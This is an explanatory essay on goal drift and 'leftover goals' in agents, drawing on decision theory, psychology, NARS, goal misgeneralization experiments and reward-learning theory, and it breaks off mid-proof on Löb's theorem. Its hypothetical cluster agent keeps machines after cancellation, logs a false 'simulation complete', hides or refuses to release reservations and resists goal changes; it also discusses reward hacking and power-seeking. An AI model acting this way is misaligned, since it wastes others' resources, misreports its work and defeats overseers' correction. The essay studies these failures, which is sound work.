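# Unintended goal drift in agents with incomplete self-knowledge

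## What does it mean for a goal to outlive its reason?

Most goals exist for the sake of other goals. A traveller wants a train ticket because she wants to be in Vienna on Monday, and she wants to be in Vienna because a client there has asked to see her. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring something about, such as a person, a program or a firm. An *instrumental goal* is one that an agent pursues because it believes the goal serves another, and a *final goal* is one that it pursues for its own sake. The goal that gives the reason for an instrumental goal is the *parent goal*, and the instrumental goal is its *child goal*.

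The reason for a child goal consists of the parent goal and the belief that the child goal serves it. If either is lost, the reason is gone, and usually the child goal goes too. Someone who learns that the Vienna meeting is off stops queueing for the ticket. But sometimes a child goal still steers behaviour after its reason is gone, with no other goal to support it. We can call this a "leftover goal".

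Leftover goals are one form of *goal drift*, in which the goals an agent acts on move away over time from those it was given. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the term for the worrying possibility that AI systems which start out promoting human values end up with goals humans would not endorse. Experimenters have since begun to measure drift in language-model agents. A leftover goal can be much more mundane than the case that paper describes, like a forgotten calendar entry. The child goal can stay the same while everything that used to justify it changes.

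### The reserved machines

Suppose a research group tells the software agent that runs its computing jobs to finish a simulation by 31 March. The agent believes this needs 200 machines, so it adopts the goal of keeping 200 machines reserved on a shared cluster. On 10 March the group cancels the simulation, and the agent removes it from its task list but keeps the machines reserved. This prevents anyone else from using 4,800 machine-hours a day, or 100,800 over the 21 days to the old deadline. The reservation continues even after 31 March, because the deadline applied only to the simulation and the goal of keeping 200 machines reserved has no end date.

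In textbook decision theory, a goal cannot outlive its reason. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) describes a minimal decision system with four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a function that gives the probability of each outcome for each action. The system picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is each outcome's utility times its probability, summed over all outcomes. In his example, a sister has pneumonia. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The system stores no separate value for penicillin, so if it came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the expected utility of giving it would drop at once.

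The same arithmetic works for the machines. Let V be the worth of finishing the simulation on time, p₁ the chance of that with the reservation, p₀ the chance without it, and c the cost of holding the machines for the next three weeks. Then:

worth of the reservation = V × (p₁ − p₀) − c

With invented numbers (V = 100, p₁ = 0.9, p₀ = 0.1, c = 20), the reservation is worth 60 while the simulation is on. Four things can then happen to it.

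| What happens | Calculation | Worth of keeping the machines |
|---|---|---|
| The group cancels the simulation (parent goal removed) | 0 × (0.9 − 0.1) − 20 | −20 |
| The simulation finishes early (parent goal achieved) | 100 × (1 − 1) − 20 | −20 |
| A trial run shows that 40 machines do just as well (linking belief false) | 100 × (0.9 − 0.9) − 16, for the 160 surplus machines | −16 |
| The group cancels the simulation, but a forecasting job worth 50 also needs the machines (second goal) | 0 + 50 × (0.8 − 0) − 20 | 20 |

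The goal "keep the machines reserved" outlives its reason whether the simulation is cancelled or succeeds, though the case of success is easier to overlook. The goal describes a state to maintain and specifies no end point, so it remains in force after the simulation finishes.

A goal that rested on a false belief is leftover only if the agent has learned the truth and kept the goal anyway. If the agent has taken in the result of the trial run and still holds 200 machines, its hold on the surplus 160 is leftover. If it never saw the result, it still has its reason, but the reason is wrong, and telling the agent the facts ought to correct the mistake. Likewise, an agent that never got the cancellation message is merely misinformed. So a reason is "gone" only when it is gone from the agent's own goals and beliefs.

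In the last row, the reservation is not a leftover goal because the forecast now supports it, even though the agent made it for a simulation that no longer exists. Support can also be partial (the forecast might need only 50 machines) or late (it might start on 14 March, which leaves the reservation without a purpose for four days). An observer watching the cluster sees the same 200 machines and the same 4,800 machine-hours a day in the first and last rows. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to remove the forecast as well and see whether the agent released the machines.

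An agent that reran this calculation every morning, and acted on the answer, could not have a leftover goal. But Yudkowsky grants that his scheme is not an efficient way to compute decisions in the real world. Practical planners aim at an intermediate state that tends to lead to what they want. He regards this intermediate goal as a computational shortcut that a planner should discard wherever it stops working, so a leftover goal is a shortcut that the planner kept after it stopped working.

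### Means that became ends

There is some disagreement about how often a goal outlives its reason in a single mind. In a companion essay, *Lost Purposes* (2007), Yudkowsky writes that he rarely notices people losing track of plans they devised themselves. Someone going to the supermarket only for chocolate, for example, drops the trip on hearing that it has run out. He sees the problem mostly in large organisations.

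Seventy years earlier the psychologist Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, had put it at the centre of individual personality. He was arguing against theories that traced every adult motive to a few instincts. William McDougall's theory, for example, attributed a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac to the parental instinct. Allport agreed that every motive grows out of something earlier, but denied that the earlier thing still drives it. He wrote that any remaining bond is "historical, not functional". A man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and still craves the sea. A miser who learned thrift when he was desperately poor keeps hoarding after he no longer needs to. A student chooses a course for its convenient hour and stays absorbed in the subject for life.

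The two views conflict less than they seem to. A shopping trip lasts half an hour and the whole plan fits in one head, while Allport's motives form over years. Still, his everyday cases are weak evidence for leftover goals in the strict sense, because other goals may now support the old one. The banker, for example, may now want the sea for its quiet. The experiments Allport collected are better evidence. In one, Olson put collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on the ears of rats, which set off scratching and cleaning movements, and did it again four days later. A month after the start, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still making a great many of the movements. Allport also cites industrial research in which workers sped up for a special incentive and kept the faster pace after it ended. In both cases somebody took the original reason away and looked at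 what was left, though a rat's scratching may not count as a goal.

McDougall objected to an earlier version of the idea. If means can turn into motives, he argued, then the best-practised skills ought to be the strongest motives, yet people hardly ever walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport found this cogent and narrowed the claim. A skill motivates a person while it is still imperfect, but once it is automatic, the person uses it only to serve some other motive. Scholars and craftsmen stay interested because they never finish perfecting their skills.

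That concession matters for the machines because the reservation could persist in two different ways. The agent might now work to keep it, making a new one if a power cut wiped it out and turning down other jobs to protect it. Or a script might renew the reservation every night, and the agent would not try to restore it if the script failed. Both are leftover goals, since the old goal still affects what happens to the machines, but only in the first case has the child goal become a final goal. Hendrycks and colleagues call that change "intrinsification". Their main example is money, which people first want for what it buys and often later want even with nothing in mind to buy. They think AI agents trained by reward could feasibly intrinsify conditions that often accompany success, though they also say that their discussion of goal drift is the most speculative part of their paper.

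The sociologist Robert Merton described the organisational version in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). He argued that a bureaucracy needs reliable behaviour, so it demands strict devotion to its rules. Officials then come to see the rules as absolute, no longer relative to any purpose, and adapt badly to cases that the rule-makers did not foresee. As a result, the same things that make the office efficient in general make it inefficient in particular cases. Merton called this "displacement of goals". He had touched on it in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), which describes groups that forget the original purposes and cling almost obsessively to the prescribed conduct.

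His main example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he meant to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalization bureau held that he had broken this condition by going to Antarctica, even though he sailed on an American-flagged ship as a member of an American expedition. The residence rule still had its purpose, but the belief that enforcing it served that purpose was wrong in this instance, so Balchen's case belongs with the trial run that showed 40 machines to be enough.

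Merton cites Allport and calls their accounts complementary, since Allport's concerns psychological mechanisms and his own concerns social structure. Promotion by seniority, pensions and rising salaries all reward officials for sticking to the rules, so an official may have a good reason of his own to enforce a pointless rule. Merton did not think self-interest explained everything, because officials also take pride in their craft and resist changes that others impose. Yudkowsky gives a starker example, in which someone is paid each time they open a car door and does not care whether the driver ever reaches the supermarket. A goal may therefore be leftover for the organisation while still earning someone a living, so in any system with several agents, whether a goal is leftover depends on whose goal it is. The idea reached AI through Allport's work. Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence*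 extends his concept of functional autonomy to reasoning systems in general and calls the result "goal alienation".

### Other ways for a goal to go wrong

An agent that persists in something useless need not have a leftover goal. Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, sort changes in an agent's effective goals into four kinds:

- *Motivation drift* is an actual change in what the agent wants, as when a person learns to like mushrooms.
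- *Representation drift* leaves the wants alone and changes the concepts. Someone decides that cows count as pets, and starts to protect cows.
- *Motivation hacking* is deliberate. The agent rewrites the part of itself that assigns value, so that its goals become easier to satisfy.
- *Representation hacking* is deliberate too, but the agent alters its picture of the world. An agent that values fluffy bunnies simulates some and spares itself the trouble of keeping real ones.

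They treat both kinds of hacking as forms of "wireheading", a word from a 1969 short story by Larry Niven about electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres.

Leftover goals are only one kind of motivation drift, since a new taste for mushrooms, for example, can arise without a parent goal. The paper's best example comes from a 2016 dissertation by Pärnpuu. A Christian who helps the poor loses her faith but continues to help them. Herd and colleagues interpret her original reason as following God's word to attain a happy afterlife, a reason she no longer has. If asked why she continues, she might mention a new moral philosophy or general decency.

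Her goal is not leftover if the new philosophy is really why she has it. In that case she is like the agent whose machines now serve a forecast. If she would go on helping without the philosophy, the goal does not depend on it and is leftover. Herd and colleagues lean towards the second reading. They argue that a subgoal acquires value of its own through long association with a more central goal, and that people then find new justifications for what they already want. They offer this as a hypothesis and report no experiment. The case is also awkward because few people would want her to stop.

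Herd and colleagues suspect that this kind of drift protects people from something worse. A machine might have one fixed goal, to maximise diamonds, with a diamond defined by carbon atoms that each attach to four others. Even with a definition this precise, the machine would have to work out again what counts as a diamond once it learned about quarks. A person whose theory of the world collapses still has most of her old values, because by then they no longer depend on the theory. A designer can rule out motivation drift by hard-wiring the goal, but the goal's effect then depends entirely on how the machine interprets the wording, which increases the danger from representation drift.

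The example of the reserved machines also helps distinguish between similar failures. If the agent comes to count virtual machines as machines and packs 200 of them onto a single server, the wording of its goal has stayed the same but the meaning has changed, which is representation drift. If it instead writes "simulation complete" in its progress log without running anything, it has falsified the evidence of success, but the parent goal is still in force.

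Deliberate protection of a goal is the easiest case to confuse with a leftover goal, because in both the agent seems to ignore the cancellation. An agent protecting its goal hides the reservation from the group, or refuses to release it, because it predicts that the simulation will otherwise never finish. Herd and colleagues explain why an agent might avoid changing its own goals. If it judges every action by its current goals, it will judge a change of goals the same way, and it will give a low rating to a future in which it no longer pursues them. They find this argument valid in the abstract but not entirely compelling. The same reasoning would lead the agent to resist a change from outside. But an agent that protects its reservation this way still has its reason for keeping it, while a leftover goal persists without one.

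Last, the goal may have been wrong from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a spot where it could hit the same three over and over without finishing the race. The points were a poor stand-in for racing from the beginning, whereas a leftover goal was right to pursue until its reason expired. The equivalent on the cluster would be a group that rewards its agent for the number of machines it holds, as a rough measure of readiness, and ends up with an agent that hoards them.

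### What an agent may not know about its goals

An agent's *self-model* is what it represents about itself, including its goals and the reasons for them. Human self-models have large gaps. As Yudkowsky notes, people cannot list which of their values they derived from which others, and they probably do not even store how they acquired each one. They can look for these links by imagining dilemmas ("would you still want this if it did not lead to that?"), but he warns that this method is error-prone.

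An agent can lack three kinds of self-knowledge. Suppose the group asks its agent on 15 March what it is working towards. If it names two other jobs and leaves out the reservation, it does not know *which goals it acts on*. If it lists the reservation but cannot say where the reservation came from, it does not know *why it has the goal*. If it answers both questions correctly and adds that the simulation is off, but has no idea what keeps the reservation going, it does not know *what mechanism drives it*. The mechanism might be a nightly script that renews the reservation, a line in a memory file, or a habit from training.

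A goal is most likely to outlive its reason when the agent doesn't know the reason. *Lost Purposes* gives the example of a swordsman who learned the art from others instead of working it out himself. He may not know why he parries at one moment and springs at another, so he fails to see when the rule has an exception. An agent with no record that the machines were reserved for the simulation is in the same position on 10 March. When it learns of the cancellation, it has no information linking that news to the reservation.

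Knowing why a motive began does not always end it. Allport cites William Ellery Leonard, whose book *The Locomotive God* is about his own intense phobia. Leonard traced the phobia to a locomotive that had frightened him as a child. He could explain very well why he had been afraid then, but not why he was still afraid, and finding the origin did not relieve the fear.

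## How does an agent lose the reason and keep the goal?

The simplest way for an agent to end up with a leftover goal is to have no record of the reason for it. An agent can also remember the reason but act on an outdated estimate of the reservation's value. Some agents never had the reason, because their trainers rewarded the reservation directly.

### Forgetting where a goal came from

The computer scientist Pei Wang designed a reasoning program, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), that lets go of its reasons as a matter of course. He meant it for situations in which a system has too little knowledge, memory and time for the problems it faces. A goal in NARS is a statement that the system tries to make true. Following the description in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the goal "the simulation is finished by 31 March" would lead to something like this:

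1. NARS selects a belief that bears on the goal, for example that keeping 200 machines reserved leads, to some extent, to a finished simulation.
2. From the goal and the belief together it derives a child goal, "200 machines are reserved".
3. It does not act on the child goal yet. It uses it to adjust the *desire-value* of the statement, which measures how desirable the statement is according to all the goals that NARS has considered so far.
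4. If the desire-value is high enough, NARS begins to pursue the statement as a goal.

The third step is a precaution, since a system that acted on every new goal immediately might undermine a more important one. After the fourth step, NARS processes the child goal just as it does the parent, and does not permanently keep the link between them. Wang contrasts this with a conventional program, where a subroutine runs only as part of the routine that called it and cannot outlast it.

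Pooling the desires already loses information. Suppose, to simplify, that desire-values add up, and that the simulation contributes 60 to the reservation and a smaller job contributes 15. NARS stores 75. When the group cancels the simulation, the value should fall to 15, but a system that kept only the total has no record that 60 of the 75 came from the simulation.

The parent goal can also disappear without anyone cancelling it. NARS constantly drops low-priority goals to make room for new ones, so it could drop the goal of running the simulation and keep the machines reserved. Wang calls the general outcome "goal alienation". The child goal's only remaining link to its parent is that it was derived from it. In bad cases the child goal gets in the parent's way, for example if the reservation used up the money the group needed to finish the simulation.

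In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), Wang gives two reasons for not keeping the link between a goal and the parent goal it came from. First, a system with limited resources cannot keep a complete record of how it derived its goals, or even consider all its goals at each decision. Second, the loss of a parent goal is weak evidence that the child goal is useless, because another goal may still need the child or the same parent may return later.

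Limited memory is a good reason not to keep complete records of why each goal was adopted, but a much weaker reason not to keep partial ones. A one-line note such as "for the simulation" takes almost no memory. But if every goal and belief rests on three others, five levels of justification for a single goal contain 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 items, and a change in any one of them might matter. So limited memory explains why an agent will lose some of its reasons, but not why it must lose the most recent and most obvious one. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where an extract of Wang's paper appeared, asked whether he was claiming that any practical method of deriving goals must produce inconsistent ones, or that inconsistency is a good thing. Wang seems to believe a bit of both, since he considers alienation inevitable in an intelligent system and also credits it with much of what people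 admire in such systems. He argues from the design of NARS and reports no experiment in which somebody removed a parent goal and observed what happened to the child goal.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman made a parallel point about beliefs in *Change in View* (1986). People seldom keep track of the evidence that first led them to a belief, because this would clutter their limited memory with things they will almost never need. If that evidence is later discredited, they may not notice that the belief depended on it. Harman thought that a person could reasonably keep a belief after forgetting its grounds, but should give it up when she positively believes that the grounds were bad. An agent that finds 200 reserved machines and no note about them is in a similar position, since it has no reason to keep them but also no reason to think they are useless.

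People can keep a belief even after learning that the grounds for it were bad. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments, with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then received a score unrelated to their performance. *Belief Perseverance*, a page on the website Changing Minds, gives the scores as 10, 17 or 24 right out of 25, with a third of the participants receiving each. The experimenters then explained that they had fixed the scores in advance and at random. Participants understood and accepted this, but the false scores still influenced how they rated their own ability and how well they predicted they would do next time.

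In the second experiment, people who watched and overheard the whole procedure also kept their first impressions of the participants after the explanation. Ross and colleagues found that a fuller debriefing, which also discussed how such impressions persist once the evidence for them is gone, was generally enough to remove the participants' false beliefs about themselves.

Forgetting is a poor explanation for these results, because the experimenters had just identified the evidence and discredited it. Ross and colleagues suspected biased attribution. A woman who believes she scored 24 can easily think of explanations, such as a gift for reading people, and may still find them convincing after the score is discredited. If so, forgetting the original grounds, as Harman describes, is only part of why beliefs persist, since a belief can also gain new support while its old support is still in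 place.

The experiments concern beliefs, so applying them to goals takes care. Suppose the agent reserved 200 machines because of a faulty test run, learned that the run was faulty, and went on believing that the simulation needs 200. The agent still has its reason for the goal, so the goal is not leftover. The fault is in the belief, which the agent kept after losing the evidence for it. The machines sit idle, as they would with a leftover goal, but deleting this goal would not help for long because the agent would derive it again from the same belief.

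Participants in Ross and colleagues' study could say exactly where their impression had come from, but they lost it only after someone told them why it persisted. An agent built like NARS does not even know why it has the goal.

### Stored values that lag behind the facts

Keeping a record of the reason does not help an agent that never consults the record when it chooses. Many learning systems choose by *cached values*. A cached value is a stored estimate of how good an action is, which the agent uses without working out again what the action leads to. The agent corrects the estimate a little each time it tries the action:

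Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value, r is the reward the agent has just received, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. If the action has always earned 10, Q settles at 10. If the reward then drops to 0 and α = 0.1, Q falls to 10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 9 after one try, 8.1 after two, and 10 × 0.9ⁿ after n tries, which is 3.49 after 10 tries and 1.22 after 20.

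How long the agent persists depends on the value of its best alternative. If that value is 3, the agent will choose the worthless action 12 more times before it switches. With a lower α of 0.01, it will do so 120 times.

Those figures assume that the agent keeps trying. Q falls only when the agent takes the action and gets no reward, so if it never tries the action again, Q stays at 10. Q also stays at 10 if the agent's weights are frozen, meaning that its developers have stopped adjusting the numbers that training set inside its network. The agent can then keep choosing the action without reward for as long as it runs. Telling it about the cancellation doesn't change Q, because the update rule uses only the rewards the agent receives. A planner that works out the consequences afresh, like Yudkowsky's decision system in the pneumonia example, drops the value to 0 as soon as it is told.

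The delay is longer for a means than for the end it serves. Suppose that reserving machines earns nothing by itself but lets the agent run the simulation, which earns 10. The usual extension of the rule updates the value of the first step towards the stored value of the second, so both settle at 10. Then the reward for running the simulation disappears. In the next round the value of running falls to 9, but the value of reserving stays at 10, because running still had a stored value of 10 when the agent made the reservation. The gap persists as the rounds go on:

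| Rounds since the reward stopped | Cached value of running the simulation | Cached value of reserving machines | Either value for a planner that recomputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 7.36 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 3.92 | 0 |

After 20 rounds, the agent values the reservation about three times as highly as the simulation, even though the simulation was the only reason for the reservation. The reservation's value is still falling and will reach almost nothing if the agent continues, so the agent has not come to want the machines for their own sake. But if its developers freeze the weights at round 10, the reservation's value will stay at 7.36.

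Psychologists look for the same pattern in animals by spoiling a reward and checking whether the animal still works for it, a procedure called outcome devaluation. In an experiment reported in 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then let the rats eat the pellets away from the lever and injected the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets than a comparison group that had received pellets and injections at separate times. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

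The test depends on withholding the pellets. If pellets had still dropped, each press would have had an unpleasant result, and that alone would have lowered the cached value of pressing. Without them, a rat that now disliked the pellets could press less than the others only by combining two things it had learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are bad. These rats did press less, so they were acting at least partly on what the lever was for. Some of the remaining pressing seemed unaffected by the devaluation, and Dickinson later wrote that he and Adams had suspected it was habit.

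In 1982 Adams then varied the amount of practice. One group of rats earned 100 rewards by pressing the lever before he devalued the pellets, and another earned 500. The rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the devaluation. The rats with 500 pressed as much as rats whose pellets had not been devalued. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that extended training also made human adults less sensitive to devaluation.

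This is about as close as animal research comes to a leftover goal in a controlled setting, since the experimenter removes the value of the outcome and the behaviour continues. But the effect of practice is less dependable than the contrast between 100 and 500 suggests. Colwill and Rescorla (1985, 1988) found that rats remained sensitive to the value of the outcome even after long training. A rival explanation does not involve cached values. Practice may fuse separate movements into one sequence, which the animal, once it has started, completes without checking each step against the outcome. In the cluster example, the equivalent would be a nightly script that renews the reservation along with a dozen other tasks.

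A simple cached-value learner has no self-model, so it lacks every kind of knowledge about its goals. An agent that has a planner as well as cached values, as rats and people seem to, could explain the reservation correctly and still not know *what mechanism drives the goal*, which is a cached value that its correct beliefs never change. William Ellery Leonard, who understood where his phobia came from and still had it, may have been in this position. Someone who stays away from what he fears never has the harmless encounters that would correct the cached value.

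### Training that rewards the means

The agent described so far had a reason for its goal and lost track of it, but training can also produce an agent that pursues a means without ever having had the reason.

The standard demonstration is a small video game called Keys and Chests. Matthew Barnett proposed it in 2019, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues built and ran it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The player moves through a maze and picks up keys by touching them. Touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The game rewards the player for opening chests but not for collecting keys. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Their experiments generally used 100,000 generated levels and 200 million time steps of training,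 which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though it could use only half of them. The extra keys gained it nothing and took time to collect. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to pick up the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe what it had learned as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They report the result in words and as a curve of average reward but don't count the surplus keys, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

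Training failed to correct this because "get keys" and "get keys as long as there are chests to open" earned the same reward in every training maze. Those mazes had more chests than keys, so the agent never met a useless key. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, every key can open a chest, whereas in one with 10 keys and 3 chests, seven of the keys are useless. Langosco and colleagues add that keys give a learner more frequent feedback than chests do, which may be why the agent learned the simpler goal.

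Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a similar failure in a game where the reason for collecting shields disappears partway through. An agent gathers apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields. When a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield are destroyed, so in a long episode the monsters eventually run out and shields become useless. An agent trained on 25-step episodes had hardly ever seen that happen. In longer episodes it shifted somewhat from shields towards apples, but less than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, and it collected more shields and fewer apples than that agent. The problem disappeared with training on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters.

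These fixes suggest that the problem is just missing experience. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested how much experience is enough by varying the mixture of levels in a rebuilt Keys and Chests. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and revealing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Under standard training, the agent kept over-collecting keys until about 10% of the levels were revealing. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in a coin-collecting game.

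Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a small share of revealing levels may not help. If scores range from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are revealing, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can lose at most the whole score on that 1%, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Real training stops short of the best possible score. If it stops once an agent scores within 0.01 of the best, the agent with the wrong goal qualifies. The theorem shows only that this can happen. It doesn't establish which goal the agent will actually learn, because that depends on what is easier for the network to learn.

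Their remedy is to train the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score, so that it trains more on the rare levels where pursuing the wrong goal lowers its score. This usually worked better than standard training, but in Keys and Chests one version did worse. That version estimated the best possible score from the best score seen so far, and an agent seldom reaches a high score by luck in mazes with few chests.

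All these agents are small networks playing simple games. They show that a means can replace an end during training, but not how often this happens in larger systems. They also fit the idea of a leftover goal imperfectly, because a leftover goal starts as an instrumental goal, and there is no sign that the key-collecting network ever believed that keys served anything else. The reason for collecting keys was in the design of the game and never in the network, so the keys are a means that has outlived its use only from the designers' point of view.

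The reward in Keys and Chests was correct, but the reward itself can also be wrong. Developers often train a second system to estimate what people want, and use its estimates as the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that these estimates can confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want as a step towards something else, and that even a slight confusion can ruin the outcome.

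Their example has three states and translates easily to the cluster. In the first state, the agent waits in a queue, which earns 0 per step. In the second, it holds the machines, which earns −1 per step. In the third, it has a finished simulation, which earns a large reward, say 20, and then it returns to the queue. The agent can stay in the second state indefinitely, but getting there from the queue takes, say, 100 steps on average. An agent that does what people want therefore repeats a loop of about 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19 each time, or about 0.19 per step. The worst it can do is hold the machines forever, which earns −1 per step.

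Now suppose that the estimated reward is right except that it gives +1 for each step spent holding the machines, because that state seems promising. Under this estimate, the loop yields 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while sitting on the machines yields 1 per step. An agent that maximises the estimated reward will therefore sit on the machines, which is the worst possible behaviour.

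Marklund and colleagues define the mix-up precisely. Let r be the reward that people really assign to a state, and V its *value*, which counts what they can expect to follow from it as well. An estimated reward conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale or a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV

for some β above 0 and up to 1. Compared with waiting in the queue, holding the machines has a value of about 18.6 in this example and the finished simulation about 19.8, since anyone holding the machines is one step from the result. The numbers explain why the example is so delicate. Once β exceeds about 0.06, the agent switches from the loop to sitting on the machines. If the simulation is worth 100 and the wait is 1,000 steps, a β of about 0.011 will do. Marklund and colleagues prove the general version, that for any fixed amount of conflation, however small, a large enough final reward and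 a long enough wait make the agent stay at the intermediate step forever.

A common way of estimating a reward could produce such a mixture. It shows people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, asks which they prefer, and fits a reward to the answers. This method assumes that people compare only what happens within the clips, but someone who prefers a clip that ends with the machines reserved may be thinking of what comes next. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. They show that the method then recovers V, up to a constant, if each comparison covers a single step from the same starting state and there is unlimited data. This is conflation with β = 1, while longer clips give a mixture.

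At least one case in practice looks like this. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely without going for the key. The player can return to the top rung repeatedly but can finish the level only once, and these are the two features that make the three-state example go wrong.

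Designers often reward a means deliberately because rewarding progress speeds up learning, and Marklund and colleagues cite work from 1999 on ways to do so without changing which behaviour comes out best. Their theorem on slight conflation applies only to the three-state example, and they expect their definition to be too strict for most real systems. Still, their work challenges the hopeful view that rewarding sensible steps will at worst make an agent work the way a person would. A person takes those steps to get to something else, while an agent rewarded for them may pursue them for their own sake.

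In this account, the reason never reaches the agent. The people who compared the clips knew that the machines were for the simulation, but the agent received only a number for each state. It pursues their instrumental goal as a final goal. The swordsman who learned when to parry but not why is in a similar position, though he might be able to ask his teacher.

The "intrinsification" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would happen within a single agent. In their explanation, the brain comes to associate having money with getting what one wanted, until money alone sets off the reward signal. They cite experiments in which receiving money activated the reward system in adults' brains much as pleasant tastes and smells do. They suggest that an AI agent might similarly come to seek power in general if it repeatedly found that more power helped it complete tasks.

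The two-step calculation above shows how an agent could come to value a means to a reward, since the reservation acquired value only by coming before something rewarding. It is harder to explain how the agent keeps valuing the means after the reward stops. In the calculation, the reservation's value then faded, whereas the value of a final goal should not depend on later rewards. Activity in the brain's reward system cannot show whether a goal has become final, because it would look the same whether people value money for itself or still expect to spend it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that this kind of drift requires agents that go on adapting after training. That is right for acquiring new goals, but adaptation also lets old goals fade, so freezing an agent's weights prevents new goals from forming but makes existing ones permanent.

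An agent that has learned to pursue a means in training may not know which goals it acts on, a deeper gap than forgetting the reason for them. Nothing in such training requires the agent to represent its goal correctly, or at all. Langosco and colleagues found an example in a coin game. Their network had one part that chose the moves and another that estimated how good each situation was. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After training, the estimates were highest at the wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when the experimenters made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. Someone inferring the agent's goal from its estimates would have wrongly concluded that its goal was to reach the wall.

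## How well can an agent know its own goals?

An agent that could list all its goals and the reason for each could find its leftover goals by checking the list. Logicians have proved that some kinds of self-knowledge are impossible for any agent, but their proofs don't rule out such a list. People and language models have difficulty producing one for other reasons.

### What logic rules out

No finite agent can hold a complete, current copy of itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent is part of the world it tries to model, so a complete model of the world would contain a model of the agent as big as the agent itself.

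An agent that uses only part of its memory to describe the whole cannot describe it in full. Suppose an agent has 8 bits of memory and uses 4 of them to describe all 8. The memory can be in 2⁸ = 256 states, but there are only 2⁴ = 16 possible descriptions, so each description must cover 16 states on average. If the agent uses all 8 bits for the description, it has none left to think with. The description also goes out of date immediately, because writing it changes the memory.

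An agent can know its goals even if its model of itself leaves out most other details, because short notes on the goals take up little memory. It can even have its own source code, since a program can reproduce its own text. However, it cannot keep a full copy of its memory while it runs.

Under Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a particular property. This holds for any property that some programs have and others lack.

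No checker can tell, for every agent, whether it will ever release its machines. For any program, we can build an agent that first runs the program in isolation and then releases the machines. This agent releases them exactly when the program finishes, so a checker that worked for every agent could also tell whether any program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

The theorem rules out a checker that works for every agent, but many particular agents are easy to check. Anyone who reads a ten-line script that renews a reservation every night and has no release command can see that the script will never release the reservation. The theorem also applies only to what a program does, not to what is written in it, so a simple text search can determine whether an agent's memory file contains the words "for the simulation".

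Löb's theorem is about agents that reason by formal proof. If such an agent can prove the statement "if I can prove P, then P is true", then it can already prove P. With □P standing for "P is provable", the theorem reads:

□(□P → P) → □P

A consistent agent cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Such a proof would cover the statement "zero equals one", so the agent could prove that if this statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent could then prove that zero equals one, which would make it inconsistent. An agent therefore cannot guarantee in advance that all its conclusions about its own goals will be right, though it can still prove particular facts about itself.

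The theorem causes stranger trouble when an agent considers what would happen if it acted differently. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code, and it searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it finds a proof that the $5 earns more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5:

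1. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".
2. If P were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the $5.
3. P would then be true. Its first half is correct, and logic counts its second half as true because the agent does not take the $10. (An "if" statement with a false condition is always true.)
4. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this.
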